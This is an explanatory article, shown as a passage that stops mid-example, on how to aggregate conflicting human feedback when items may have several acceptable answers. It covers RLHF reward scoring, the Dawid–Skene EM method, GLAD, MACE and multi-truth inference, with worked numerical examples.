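# Aggregating conflicting human feedback when items have several acceptable answers

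## Why annotators disagree

In machine learning, human feedback means people's judgments about data or a model's output, which developers use to train or test a model. For example, a person might pick the answer to a question from a list, or mark the better of two chatbot responses. The person is called an *annotator*, and whatever they judge, such as a question, a prompt or a pair of responses, is called an *item*. Because anyone can make mistakes, developers usually give each item to several annotators, who often disagree.

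The traditional approach to disagreement makes the *one-answer assumption* that each item has exactly one correct label and every other label is an error. It therefore treats disagreement as annotator error. It estimates each annotator's *reliability*, meaning how closely their ratings follow what is acceptable, and gives reliable annotators more weight. This works well for a question like "What is the capital of Australia?" but less well for a request for advice, which may have several *acceptable answers*, meaning answers that a careful annotator applying the stated criteria would endorse. *Multi-truth inference* allows an item to have more than one acceptable answer, and uses the conflicting ratings to estimate both which answers are acceptable and how reliable each annotator is.

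### From ratings to a reward score

The choice matters for chatbots because developers train them on such ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three stages. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a *reward model*, which scores a response to a given prompt, so that its scores predict the annotators' preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get high scores.

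Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Diverging Preferences* that developers commonly merge each item's ratings into one label by majority vote before fitting a model. If three annotators out of five prefer response A, the label becomes "A is better" and the two dissenting votes are lost. Other merging rules can produce odder results. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski looks at GoEmotions, a set of 58,000 Reddit comments that annotators tagged with 28 emotion categories. For one comment, by someone glad that a long wait was over, five annotators gave five different answers: excitement and joy; approval and relief; admiration; gratitude; approval and desire. The dataset's makers kept only tags that at least two people had chosen, so the comment was labeled "approval", which three of the five had not picked. A language model trained on the merged tags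 predicted them better than 87% of the annotators did, and Kucharski thinks the model had at best learned the merging rule.

To turn preferences into scores, developers widely use the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that an annotator prefers A to B depends only on the difference of the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two gives 0.88. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, usually by minimising the sum of $-\log P$ over those preferences.

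Suppose again that the annotators split three to two in favor of A. If we fit the scores to all five votes, the loss is lowest at $P = 0.6$, where $r_A - r_B = \ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. If we fit them to the merged label, A has won the only comparison, so the loss on that item keeps falling as the gap widens. Keeping all the votes is therefore better. But the formula still represents only how often people disagree, not why, which becomes a serious defect on open-ended prompts.

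### One vote, three explanations

For example, ten annotators might be given the prompt "Suggest a first programming language for a ten-year-old" with four candidate answers: Scratch, Python, JavaScript and COBOL. A careful annotator could easily defend Scratch, which lets a child build programs by snapping coloured blocks together, or Python, a text language with fairly plain syntax. JavaScript, the language of web pages, takes a little more effort to defend. COBOL, which dates from 1959 and is used mainly for business records, is hard to defend for a child. The annotators answer as a *forced choice*, meaning each must pick exactly one option. Six pick Scratch and four pick Python.

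The split may come from *error*, meaning that some annotators gave ratings they would withdraw on reflection. Perhaps four people skimmed the prompt, missed the child's age and named the language they would recommend to an adult beginner. They would switch to Scratch if they saw the prompt again.

But perhaps the item has *several acceptable answers*. All ten annotators think Scratch and Python are both good suggestions. The format lets each of them pick only one, so a slight lean towards Scratch produces a six-to-four split, even though they don't disagree and none of them has made a mistake.

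When annotators apply *different standards*, each endorses one answer, but not all endorse the same one. Six think a child's first programming language should spare the child typing and spelling mistakes, so they accept only Scratch. Four think the child should still be able to use the language at eighteen, so they reject Scratch.

| Source of the split | What the six who picked Scratch accept | What the four who picked Python accept | On reflection |
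|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Scratch | Python, by mistake | All ten accept only Scratch |
| Several acceptable answers | Scratch and Python | Scratch and Python | All ten still accept both |
| Different standards | Scratch | Python | Six still accept only Scratch, four only Python |

The vote is the same in every row, and collecting more forced choices would not show which row applies, but each row calls for different treatment. If the four were careless, their votes deserve less weight. If both answers are acceptable, a chatbot that suggests Python has given an acceptable answer, and a reward model should not mark it down. If the annotators' standards differ, somebody has to decide whose standard counts or whether to serve both, and estimating the annotators' reliability will not settle that. Real items also mix the three explanations. For example, an eleventh annotator who voted for COBOL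 would probably be in error, whatever the reason the other ten disagreed.

Researchers more often sort disagreement by its cause. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, group the causes by whether they lie in the data, the task design or the annotators. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) lists ten causes under uncertain sentence meaning, loose guidelines and annotator behaviour. Such lists help people write better instructions, but one cause can lead to more than one row of the table. For example, the programming prompt leaves open whether the child wants to make games or prepare for school. An annotator who sees both readings accepts an answer to either, while another who sees only one reading accepts a single answer.

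Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, come closer to the division used here. They distinguish between genuine differences in how people interpret a task, lapses of attention, and the variation that arises when someone who finds several options reasonable has to pick one. They also define the *response set* as all the options an annotator considers reasonable, which can be collected by asking for every option that applies. In the second row of the table, each annotator's response set contains Scratch and Python.

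Annotators who apply different standards may want different things, or they may understand the same word differently. For example, "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another, and actionable to a third. Ghafouri and colleagues would separate these two cases, and in the second they would fix the question before modelling anyone's values. They also point out that asking people twice will not expose the problem, since an annotator can consistently apply their own meaning of "helpful".

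### Early evidence that disagreement is not all noise

Some of the clearest early evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which annotators read two sentences, assume the first is true and judge whether the second follows. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 100 sentence pairs from each of five existing datasets and showed every pair to 50 annotators, who moved a slider between "definitely not true" (−50) and "definitely true" (50). After removing outlying annotators and pairs with too few usable ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

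Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether disagreement is only noise around a true value. If it were, the ratings of each pair should form a single bell curve, wide for a hard pair and narrow for an easy one. They set aside ten ratings per pair, fitted the rest once with a single curve and once with a mixture that could use several, and compared how well each predicted the ten. Most pairs showed agreement on one value, but in 20% the mixture had a second component with a weight above 0.2. Where the extra components made a difference, they tended to predict the held-out ratings better. A follow-up examined whether missing context could explain the disagreement, and found that the variance of the ratings rose as annotators saw more text, from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call the follow-up exploratory, since longer texts also demand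 more effort.

If a second cluster of ratings appears again in held-out ratings, random mistakes are unlikely to explain it. The cluster could still come from a misreading that many annotators share. Slider ratings also can't show whether an annotator would have accepted two answers.

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) present ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. For about two thirds of the items, annotators chose whether a statement was definitely correct given the context (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For the rest, they chose which of two events better explained how a short story got from its beginning to its end. Nie and colleagues could not use agreement with the majority to check quality, so they tested annotators on easy items with near-unanimous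 answers, both before the work started and on roughly one in ten items during it. They blocked annotators whose accuracy fell below 75%.

Five labels can be too few to distinguish an unrepresentative panel of annotators from an evenly divided population. Two of the items each had three labels for entailment and two for neutral in the original data. In one, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music; 93 of the 100 new labels were neutral. In the other, a person glides under a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety; the new labels split 50–50.

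Across the dataset, the new majority differed from the old label in 25% of the items from SNLI and 32% of those from MNLI, two standard inference collections, and in 11% of the story items. Nie and colleagues had picked SNLI and MNLI items on which only three of the five original annotators agreed, so the two higher figures do not measure how common such items are. The splits were stable when a separate group of annotators relabelled 200 items from each part. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the two groups' label distributions, which runs from 0 for identical to 1, was between 0.04 and 0.07, while an even spread over the labels scored 0.30 or more. However, the instructions told annotators who felt uncertain to choose the best category anyway, so the split on the parachute item may reflect two opposing groups of fifty, or a hundred people who would have accepted either label.

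*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) measured how many labels annotators would take back, which neither of the other two studies did. Four annotators labelled 500 items from ChaosNLI, giving each item as many labels as they thought fit and a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all 1,933 pairs of label and reason, including their own, without seeing who had written them. They stood by 89% of their own. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who gave it still stands by their reason for it. By that rule, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (about 15%) were errors, which left an average of 1.5 labels per item. The data therefore contained both errors and legitimate variety. The proportions need some caution because the items came from a pool chosen for disagreement, and because annotators read one another's reasons,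 which may have persuaded them to withdraw some labels they would otherwise have kept.

The language models that these studies tested are long out of date, but researchers still use the human labels. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) uses ChaosNLI to test the alignment of language models with ambiguous labels. According to *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), most research on natural language inference also still assumes a single true inference for each pair.

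### How common such items are

Zhang and colleagues (ICML 2025) obtained the individual ratings for two datasets of chatbot responses that had previously been released only with merged ratings. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, with three to five annotators who scored each response from 1 to 5. They counted a pair as diverging if the annotators disagreed on which response was better, unless every preference was slight or a tie. By this measure, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

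Three of the researchers then coded samples of the diverging pairs by hand, allowing several causes per pair. Length and level of detail contributed to disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and an underspecified prompt did in 20% and 22%. Mistakes in a response, which some annotators may have missed or weighed less heavily, contributed in 14% and 24%. The researchers inferred these causes without asking the annotators, and they agreed only moderately with one another. Two annotators who split over a long and a short answer may have different standards, or each may have found both answers acceptable. The overall disagreement rates of 39% and 24% therefore don't measure the share of items with several acceptable answers, which remains unknown.

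Some of the disagreement is surely error, because people also disagree with themselves. In PRISM, a dataset of human scores for chatbot responses, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one annotator scored two near-identical exchanges. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave the same exchange of greetings a 10, a 50 and a 100 on different occasions. This annotator probably had no settled view of the exchange, and ratings that annotators would not defend are a form of error. Xu and Jurgens cite an earlier estimate of about 25% for self-contradiction across four language tasks.

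### Lists, pairs and free text

How well statistics can separate the causes of disagreement depends on the form of the item. With a *closed list*, as in ChaosNLI, all annotators choose from the same labels. Researchers can count the votes for each label and, across many items, detect an annotator's habits, such as choosing "neutral" when in doubt. Annotators can also give a response set instead of a single label.

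An item that compares two responses yields only relative information. A vote for Python over COBOL has the same form as a vote for Scratch over Python, although COBOL is a poor answer and Python, which loses the second vote, is a good one. A tie can mean that both responses are fine or that neither is.

*Free text* has no preset list of answers. If annotators write their own suggestions for the ten-year-old, someone must decide whether "ScratchJr" and "a language with blocks" count as votes for Scratch before tallying them, and the next annotator may propose a language that nobody has mentioned. Researchers can avoid this by having annotators rate finished responses, but that takes many ratings and leaves every other possible answer unrated. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had 25 annotators rate each of 15 responses to each of 50 open-ended prompts, for a total of 18,750 ratings, and collected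 another 12,500 ratings comparing pairs of responses.

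## Estimating reliability when one answer is assumed correct

Majority vote is the simplest way to merge conflicting ratings, but it counts every annotator equally. *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which three annotators judge whether the two product listings in each of six pairs describe the same product. Only two pairs match. Majority vote gets one of these, a pair of iPhone 4 listings, wrong because two of the three annotators said the listings didn't match. For the other, a pair of iPad 2 listings, only two annotators answered and they disagreed, so majority vote has to pick at random. One annotator got both pairs right. On the five pairs with a clear majority, that annotator also agreed with the majority four times, while the others each did so three times. A method that gives more weight to annotators who agree more often with the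 majority therefore recovers all six answers.

Such a method needs the right answers to judge which annotators are reliable, but it also uses their reliability to work out the right answers. Developers can avoid this circularity by testing annotators on items with known answers, but somebody has to produce those answers and pay for the extra work. The alternative is to estimate both the answers and the annotators' reliability from the votes alone.

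### The Dawid–Skene model

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a model for estimating each observer's error rates from medical records, even when nobody knows the patient's true response. This model is still the standard starting point.

In the model, every item $i$ has one true label, which nobody observes and which is $k$ with probability $p_k$. Each annotator $j$ has a table of error rates, where $\pi^{(j)}_{kl}$ is the probability that the annotator gives label $l$ when the true label is $k$. Every row adds up to 1, and a perfect annotator has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The table can capture habits that a single accuracy figure can't, such as often labelling true entailments "neutral" but rarely labelling true neutrals "entailment". If the only labels are yes and no, the table has two free numbers, which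 are sensitivity (how often the annotator says yes when yes is right) and specificity (how often the annotator says no when no is right). The two labels could also be "A is better" and "B is better" for a pair of chatbot responses.

The model also assumes that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed. The probability of an item's votes, given true label $k$, is then the product of one table entry per annotator. Since the true label is unknown, we add up these products over all the labels it could be, and multiply across items to get the likelihood of the whole set of votes:

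$$L = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \; p_k \prod_{j \in J_i} \pi^{(j)}_{k\,x_{ij}}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the label that annotator $j$ gave item $i$, and $J_i$ is the set of annotators who rated that item. The best estimates of the tables and the $p_k$ are the values that maximize $L$. In general, no formula gives them directly, because the sum inside the product means the unknowns can't be solved for separately.

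If we knew the true labels, we could fill in row $k$ of an annotator's table simply by counting how often the annotator gave each label to items whose true label is $k$. *Expectation-maximization* (EM) replaces the unknown labels with probabilities and alternates between two steps.

The E-step holds the tables fixed and uses Bayes' rule to compute $q_{ik}$, the probability that item $i$ has true label $k$:

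$$q_{ik} = \frac{p_k \prod_{j \in J_i} \pi^{(j)}_{k\,x_{ij}}}{\sum_{k'} p_{k'} \prod_{j \in J_i} \pi^{(j)}_{k'\,x_{ij}}}$$

The M-step holds these probabilities fixed and looks for the parameters that maximise the expected log-likelihood:

$$Q = \sum_{i} \sum_{k} q_{ik} \Big( \log p_k + \sum_{j \in J_i} \log \pi^{(j)}_{k\,x_{ij}} \Big)$$

The logarithm has turned the products into sums, so each row of each table can be solved separately. A row contributes $\sum_l c_l \log \pi_l$, where $c_l$ is the total of $q_{ik}$ over the items to which the annotator gave label $l$. Because the row must add up to 1, the maximum lies at $\pi_l = c_l / \sum_{l'} c_{l'}$. This is the same count as before, with each item counting towards row $k$ in proportion to $q_{ik}$:

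$$\pi^{(j)}_{kl} = \frac{\sum_{i \in I_j} q_{ik}\,\mathbb{1}[x_{ij}=l]}{\sum_{i \in I_j} q_{ik}}, \qquad p_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} q_{ik}$$

$I_j$ is the set of items that annotator $j$ rated, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing much. $L$ never falls between rounds, because $Q$ plus a constant is a lower bound on $\log L$ that equals it at the current estimates, so raising the bound also raises $\log L$. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". But Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* that EM guarantees only a local maximum, so the starting point matters. People often start with each label's share of the votes.

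A simpler version gives each annotator a single accuracy $a_j$ and spreads the errors evenly over the other $K-1$ labels. If all labels are equally common, the E-step amounts to a weighted vote that gives annotator $j$ weight $\log \frac{(K-1)\,a_j}{1-a_j}$. The weight is zero for an annotator who guesses at random and negative for one who does worse.

### Two rounds by hand

Suppose five annotators answer ten factual yes/no questions. The true answer is yes for items 1 to 5 and no for items 6 to 10, but the algorithm gets only the votes. The last three rows give the probability of "yes" at the start and after each round.

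| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | N | N | N | N | N |
| B | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | N | N | N | N | N |
| C | Y | N | Y | Y | N | Y | Y | N | N | N |
| D | Y | Y | N | Y | N | Y | N | Y | N | N |
| E | Y | Y | Y | N | N | Y | N | N | Y | N |
| Vote share | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
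| Round 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Round 2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Majority vote gets items 5 and 6 wrong.

Round 1 begins with the M-step. The yes-vote shares of the 10 items add up to 5, so $p_{yes} = 5/10 = 0.5$. Annotator A said yes to items 1 to 5, whose shares add up to 3.8, so A's estimated probability of saying yes when the answer is yes is 3.8/5 = 0.76. Annotator C said yes to items 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7, whose shares add up to 3.4, so C's estimate is 3.4/5 = 0.68. The votes are symmetrical, so the same figures apply to saying no when the answer is no. B has the same figures as A, and D and E have the same as C.

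The E-step for item 5, where A and B said yes and the others no, compares two products:

- If the answer is yes: 0.5 × 0.76² × 0.32³ = 0.00946
- If the answer is no: 0.5 × 0.24² × 0.68³ = 0.00906

The probability of yes is therefore 0.00946 / (0.00946 + 0.00906) = 0.51. A and B have weights of 1.15 each and the others 0.75 each, so the two votes for yes (2.30 in total) narrowly outweigh the three for no (2.25).

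In round 2, the M-step uses the new probabilities. A's estimated reliability rises to 0.87 because the items on which A opposed the majority now count less against A, while C's stays at 0.69. For item 5, the products for yes and no are now 0.0117 and 0.0026, so the probability of yes is 0.82. After a third round, that probability is 0.99. The reliability estimates end up at 1 for A and B and 0.6 for C, D and E.

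The algorithm can do this because A and B agree on all ten items, while every other pair agrees on only six. If annotators make mistakes independently, two who are often wrong will rarely agree on so many items.

### Adding item difficulty and spamming

Dawid and Skene's model gives an annotator the same error rates on easy and hard items. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, add item difficulty in GLAD, a model for two labels. The probability that annotator $j$ labels item $i$ correctly is $1/(1+e^{-\alpha_j \beta_i})$, where $\alpha_j$ is the annotator's ability and $1/\beta_i$ is the item's difficulty. An annotator with an ability of 1 is right 88% of the time on an item with $\beta = 2$, but only 55% of the time on one with $\beta = 0.2$. An annotator with negative ability tends to give the opposite of the true label, so their labels are still informative.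 In a simulation with 50 annotators and 1,000 images, half of them hard, GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, against 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for majority vote. (The reported ratio of good to bad annotators, 25 to 1, is probably reversed, because the good ones were right at least 95% of the time and majority vote would then hardly ever fail.) On 160 real photographs, which 20 annotators labeled as showing either smiles of enjoyment or social smiles, GLAD matched expert labels 78% of the time and majority vote 72%. But GLAD still assumes one true label. If annotators split because both labels are acceptable, the split can only be attributed to a hard item or weak annotators.

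*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) addresses the different problem of paid annotators who click through items to maximise their earnings. In its model, MACE, an annotator either gives the true label or "spams" by drawing a label from a personal distribution, regardless of the item. The probability of not spamming serves as a trustworthiness score. For example, somebody who pays attention 60% of the time and otherwise clicks the first of four options will always be right when the first option is true, and 60% of the time when another one is. For $K$ possible labels, MACE needs only $K$ free numbers per annotator, whereas a full error table needs $K(K-1)$, or 12 for four labels. Hovy and colleagues report that MACE matched more complex systems and held up well against adversarial annotators. However, it treats any steady departure from the consensus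 as spam, including a careful annotator's preference for a different acceptable answer.

### How the methods compare

Zheng and colleagues ran 17 algorithms, not including MACE, on five datasets, four of which have fixed labels. In the first, annotators decide whether two listings show the same product, and in the second, whether a tweet is positive about a company. In the third, they rate how relevant a document is to a topic, and in the fourth, how suitable a website is for children, both with four options. The table gives the results of four methods in percent.

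| | Same product (F1) | Positive tweet (accuracy) | Document relevance (accuracy) | Website rating (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes per item | 3 | 20 | 4.9 | 8.4 |
| Majority vote | 59.05 | 93.31 | 54.19 | 36.04 |
| One accuracy per annotator | 63.59 | 95.10 | 48.21 | 35.34 |
| GLAD | 60.17 | 95.20 | 53.59 | 36.47 |
| Dawid–Skene | 71.59 | 96.00 | 61.30 | 36.05 |

The first column uses the F1 score, which measures how well a method finds matching pairs without raising false alarms, because a method that always answered "different" would already reach 88% accuracy. Error tables have a clear advantage here because annotators are much better at rejecting pairs than at confirming matches, and a single accuracy number averages the two. Annotators need to spot only one difference to reject a pair, but must check every feature to confirm a match. On document relevance, the method that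 used a single accuracy number did worse than majority vote.

No method was best on every dataset. On the website ratings, all ten applicable methods scored between 35.3% and 36.5%. On the fifth dataset, where annotators gave numerical scores for emotion, a plain average beat the three methods that weight annotators. Greater complexity didn't help much. GLAD took 98 minutes on the relevance data, compared with 11 seconds for Dawid–Skene, and was less accurate. Initializing the methods with each annotator's score on 20 test items, which Zheng and colleagues mostly simulated, seldom changed accuracy by more than about a percentage point. They recommend majority vote to people who have about 20 votes per item and want something simple, and Dawid–Skene to those who want very good results with little overhead.

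Ibrahim and colleagues report that Dawid–Skene cut the error rate on three datasets labelled by paid online workers, from 35% to 30%, from 21% to 12%, and from 10% to 7%. Some rival methods did much worse than majority vote, and one was wrong 49% of the time on the third dataset.

Newer comparisons are less favourable to Dawid–Skene. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) used AI agents as annotators on four benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, majority vote was right 62.4% of the time and Dawid–Skene 50.0%. Dawid–Skene was also significantly worse on one other benchmark. A method that corrects for agents making the same mistakes reached 71% on MMLU without using any known answers, so shared errors probably caused much of Dawid–Skene's poor result there. Human annotators also make shared errors, but these figures don't show how often.

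Dawid–Skene did better in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), where one type of classifier scored 1.2 to 1.8 F1 points higher when trained on its labels than on majority-vote labels. For another type, the differences stayed below one point. However, the votes were simulated. Liao, Kar and Fidler (2021) found in *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* that simulations that spread errors evenly over the labels give overly optimistic results, because real people confuse particular labels with one another.

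If annotators are so similarly reliable that no minority can outweigh a majority, weighted and plain votes give the same answer. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) works out when majority vote is already optimal. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which majority vote beat Dawid–Skene and GLAD with 10 to 20 fairly good annotators, since the more complex models can overfit to noise.

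### When the method recovers the truth

Ibrahim and colleagues give conditions under which the votes determine the annotators' error tables. Annotators must err independently given the true label, at least three of them must have rated enough of the same items, and their tables must be informative, meaning that no row is a mixture of the others.

Two annotators are too few because the model has more unknowns than their votes can determine. With yes/no labels, two annotators can produce four combinations of votes, and the frequencies of these combinations give three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns: $p_{yes}$ and two for each annotator. Three annotators give seven numbers for seven unknowns. The need for annotators to rate enough of the same items is a real constraint, because in the datasets that Zheng and colleagues examined, most annotators rated only a few items and a few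 rated very many.

Even then, we can't tell from the votes alone which label is which. If we swapped yes and no in every true label and every table, the likelihood in the ten-item example would stay the same, but A and B would be wrong every time. To rule this out, we have to assume that all or most annotators are more likely to give the true label than any other. EM must also start close enough to the right solution.

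Under these conditions, and once the tables are known, the probability of a wrong label falls exponentially as annotators are added. Independence is the hardest condition to check. If B had copied A's answers in the example, the votes would be the same, and the calculation would count the copying as evidence of reliability. Ibrahim and colleagues mention similar training as a more ordinary reason that annotators may not be independent.

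### Two acceptable answers

All of these guarantees also assume that each item has one true label. Suppose instead that every item has four possible answers, two acceptable and two wrong, and that seven annotators each pick one. Four annotators always pick the first acceptable answer and two always pick the second, so none of these six ever makes a mistake. On the programming prompt, the four might say Scratch and the two Python. The seventh annotator guesses, picking each answer a quarter of the time.

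EM with one accuracy number per annotator starts from the vote shares. On average, the answers that the four picked have a share of 0.61 and those that the two picked have 0.32. The guesser's picks have 0.36, because they sometimes coincide with those of the four. The guesser is therefore ahead of the careful minority before the first E-step. That step gives the first acceptable answer a probability of about 0.99 on every item, and the next M-step produces these accuracies:

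| Annotators | True share of acceptable answers | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four who pick the first acceptable answer | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Two who pick the second acceptable answer | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| One who guesses | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Further rounds push the first two estimates towards 1 and 0. With four possible answers, a guesser is right a quarter of the time and so has a weight of about zero. Each careful minority annotator has a weight of about −4.3, so their votes count against the answers they choose. If only these three people rated a new item, the model would rank the careful pair's answer last, behind answers that nobody had chosen.

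The failure comes from assuming that each item has only one correct answer, which makes the model count the less popular of the two acceptable answers as an error. This happens even though the seven annotators chose independently, the two were perfectly careful, and everybody rated every item. Collecting more items would make the estimates more precise but would not fix the problem.

Full error tables help with the weights in some cases. Suppose that every item has the same set of labels and that the acceptable ones always come in the same pairs, such as "joy" and "excitement" in emotion tagging. The table can then show that these two annotators always say "excitement" when the true label is "joy". Their votes for "excitement" become strong evidence for "joy", so they regain their influence, while the guesser's votes carry no weight because the rows of the guesser's table are identical. If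 the pairs change from item to item, as they do when each prompt has its own list of answers, the table can't capture this pattern. The full tables don't change the final answer in either case. The algorithm still assigns "excitement" a probability near zero and treats two flawless annotators as wrong every time.

### In defence of the one-answer model

Many tasks have one correct answer, such as deciding whether two listings show the same product or whether a patient had an operation. On such items, a stable minority is probably mistaken, and a model should discount it. Assuming one correct answer also makes estimation much easier, because the probabilities of an item's labels must add up to 1, so evidence for one label is evidence against the rest. Dawid–Skene needs no known answers, runs in seconds on tens of thousands of votes, and often corrects errors in the majority vote.

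A defender can add that developers can preserve the uncertainty by keeping a *soft label*, which is a probability for each label, instead of only the most probable label. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) describes the simplest kind, which divides each label's vote count by the total, so that six votes for Scratch and four for Python give 0.6 and 0.4. The probabilities $q_{ik}$ from the E-step are another kind.

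The posterior probability of a label can differ greatly from its vote share. If ten annotators with an accuracy of 0.8 split six to four between two equally common labels, the E-step gives odds of $4^2$, or 16 to 1, which is a probability of 0.94 for the more popular label. If a hundred such annotators split sixty to forty, the vote share is still 0.6, but the odds are $4^{20}$, or about a trillion to one. This calculation is correct if only one answer is acceptable, since a hundred independent annotators provide more evidence than ten. But if the annotators split because both answers are acceptable, the extra votes turn a mild preference into near certainty that one of the answers is wrong.

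Vote shares avoid this false confidence, but they still have to add up to 1. If a soft label gives the probability that each answer is the right one, 0.5 for Scratch and 0.5 for Python means that exactly one of them is right and that each is equally likely to be. Someone who thinks both suggestions are good would give each a probability of 1 of being acceptable. A soft label can't express that, because raising the probability of Scratch above 0.5 means lowering that of Python.

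## Judging each answer separately

Multi-truth inference separately estimates the probability that each programming language is acceptable for the ten-year-old, rather than choosing a single right one. Scratch and Python can therefore both have a probability of 0.98.

Annotators now tick every answer they would accept, so each answer collects its own yes and no votes. Forced choices don't fit this scheme, because picking one option doesn't mean rejecting the others. Much of Dawid and Skene's reasoning still applies. Sensitivity and specificity describe how an annotator judges any answer, so each prompt can have its own list of answers.

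An influential version of this idea comes from research on merging databases. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) combines lists of authors and film directors from websites that contradict one another. Its Latent Truth Model (LTM) treats each website as an annotator.

### Facts, claims and silence

In LTM, a *fact* is a pair of an item and an answer, such as a Harry Potter film and the actor Rupert Grint. Despite the name, a fact can be false. A *claim* is one annotator's yes or no to a fact. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with three websites that list the film's cast:

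| | IMDB | Netflix | BadSource.com | In the film? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Radcliffe | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Emma Watson | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rupert Grint | yes | no | no | yes |
| Johnny Depp | no | no | yes | no |

The websites only list names, so LTM needs a rule for deriving negative claims. A name that a website lists for a film counts as a positive claim. If the website lists other people for that film but omits the name, the omission counts as a negative claim. If it lists nobody for the film, there is no claim either way. A fourth website, Hulu.com, lists a cast member only for a different film, so its omission of Grint doesn't count. The rule produces seven positive and five negative claims about the Harry Potter film.

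Majority vote correctly accepts Radcliffe and Watson and correctly rejects Depp, but it wrongly rejects Grint, because only one in three websites lists him. Lowering the threshold to a third would mean accepting both Grint and Depp.

### Why one accuracy number fails

Netflix and BadSource.com are each right about two of the four names, so both have an accuracy of 1/2. Netflix lists one of the three real cast members and nobody else, which gives it a sensitivity of 1/3 and a specificity of 1. BadSource.com lists two of the three but also Depp, who wasn't in the cast, so its sensitivity is 2/3 and its specificity is 0.

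If only Netflix lists an actor, we should probably believe it, but if only BadSource.com does, we should be suspicious. A method that knows only the two sources' accuracy has to trust them equally. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) also objects that accuracy can't distinguish a source that adds false answers from one that omits true ones.

Annotators who can tick several answers may omit a right answer without adding a wrong one, or the reverse. The problem doesn't arise when each item has one right answer and each annotator picks one, because every mistake then involves both errors.

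Some earlier methods measured precision instead, which is the share of an annotator's positive claims that are correct. Precision separates Netflix (1) from BadSource.com (2/3), but it ignores negative claims. IMDB lists the whole cast, so Depp's absence from its list is good evidence that he isn't in the film, and a method based on precision alone can't use that evidence.

These figures rely on knowing the real cast. We could not work it out from the claims about this film alone, because IMDB and BadSource.com each list Radcliffe, Watson and one person whom nobody else lists. If we swapped the two websites, and swapped Grint with Depp, the table of claims would look the same. We would need claims about other films to learn which website tends to add false names.

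### Three annotators with one vote each

Suppose three annotators tick the acceptable answers in a list, and we already know how often each one ticks acceptable and unacceptable answers. Annotator 1 is good at both recognizing acceptable answers and rejecting unacceptable ones. Annotator 2 ticks few answers, but the ones they tick are rarely unacceptable. Annotator 3 ticks half of all unacceptable answers.

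| Annotator | Sensitivity | Specificity | A tick multiplies the odds by | No tick multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 8.0 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 0.60 |

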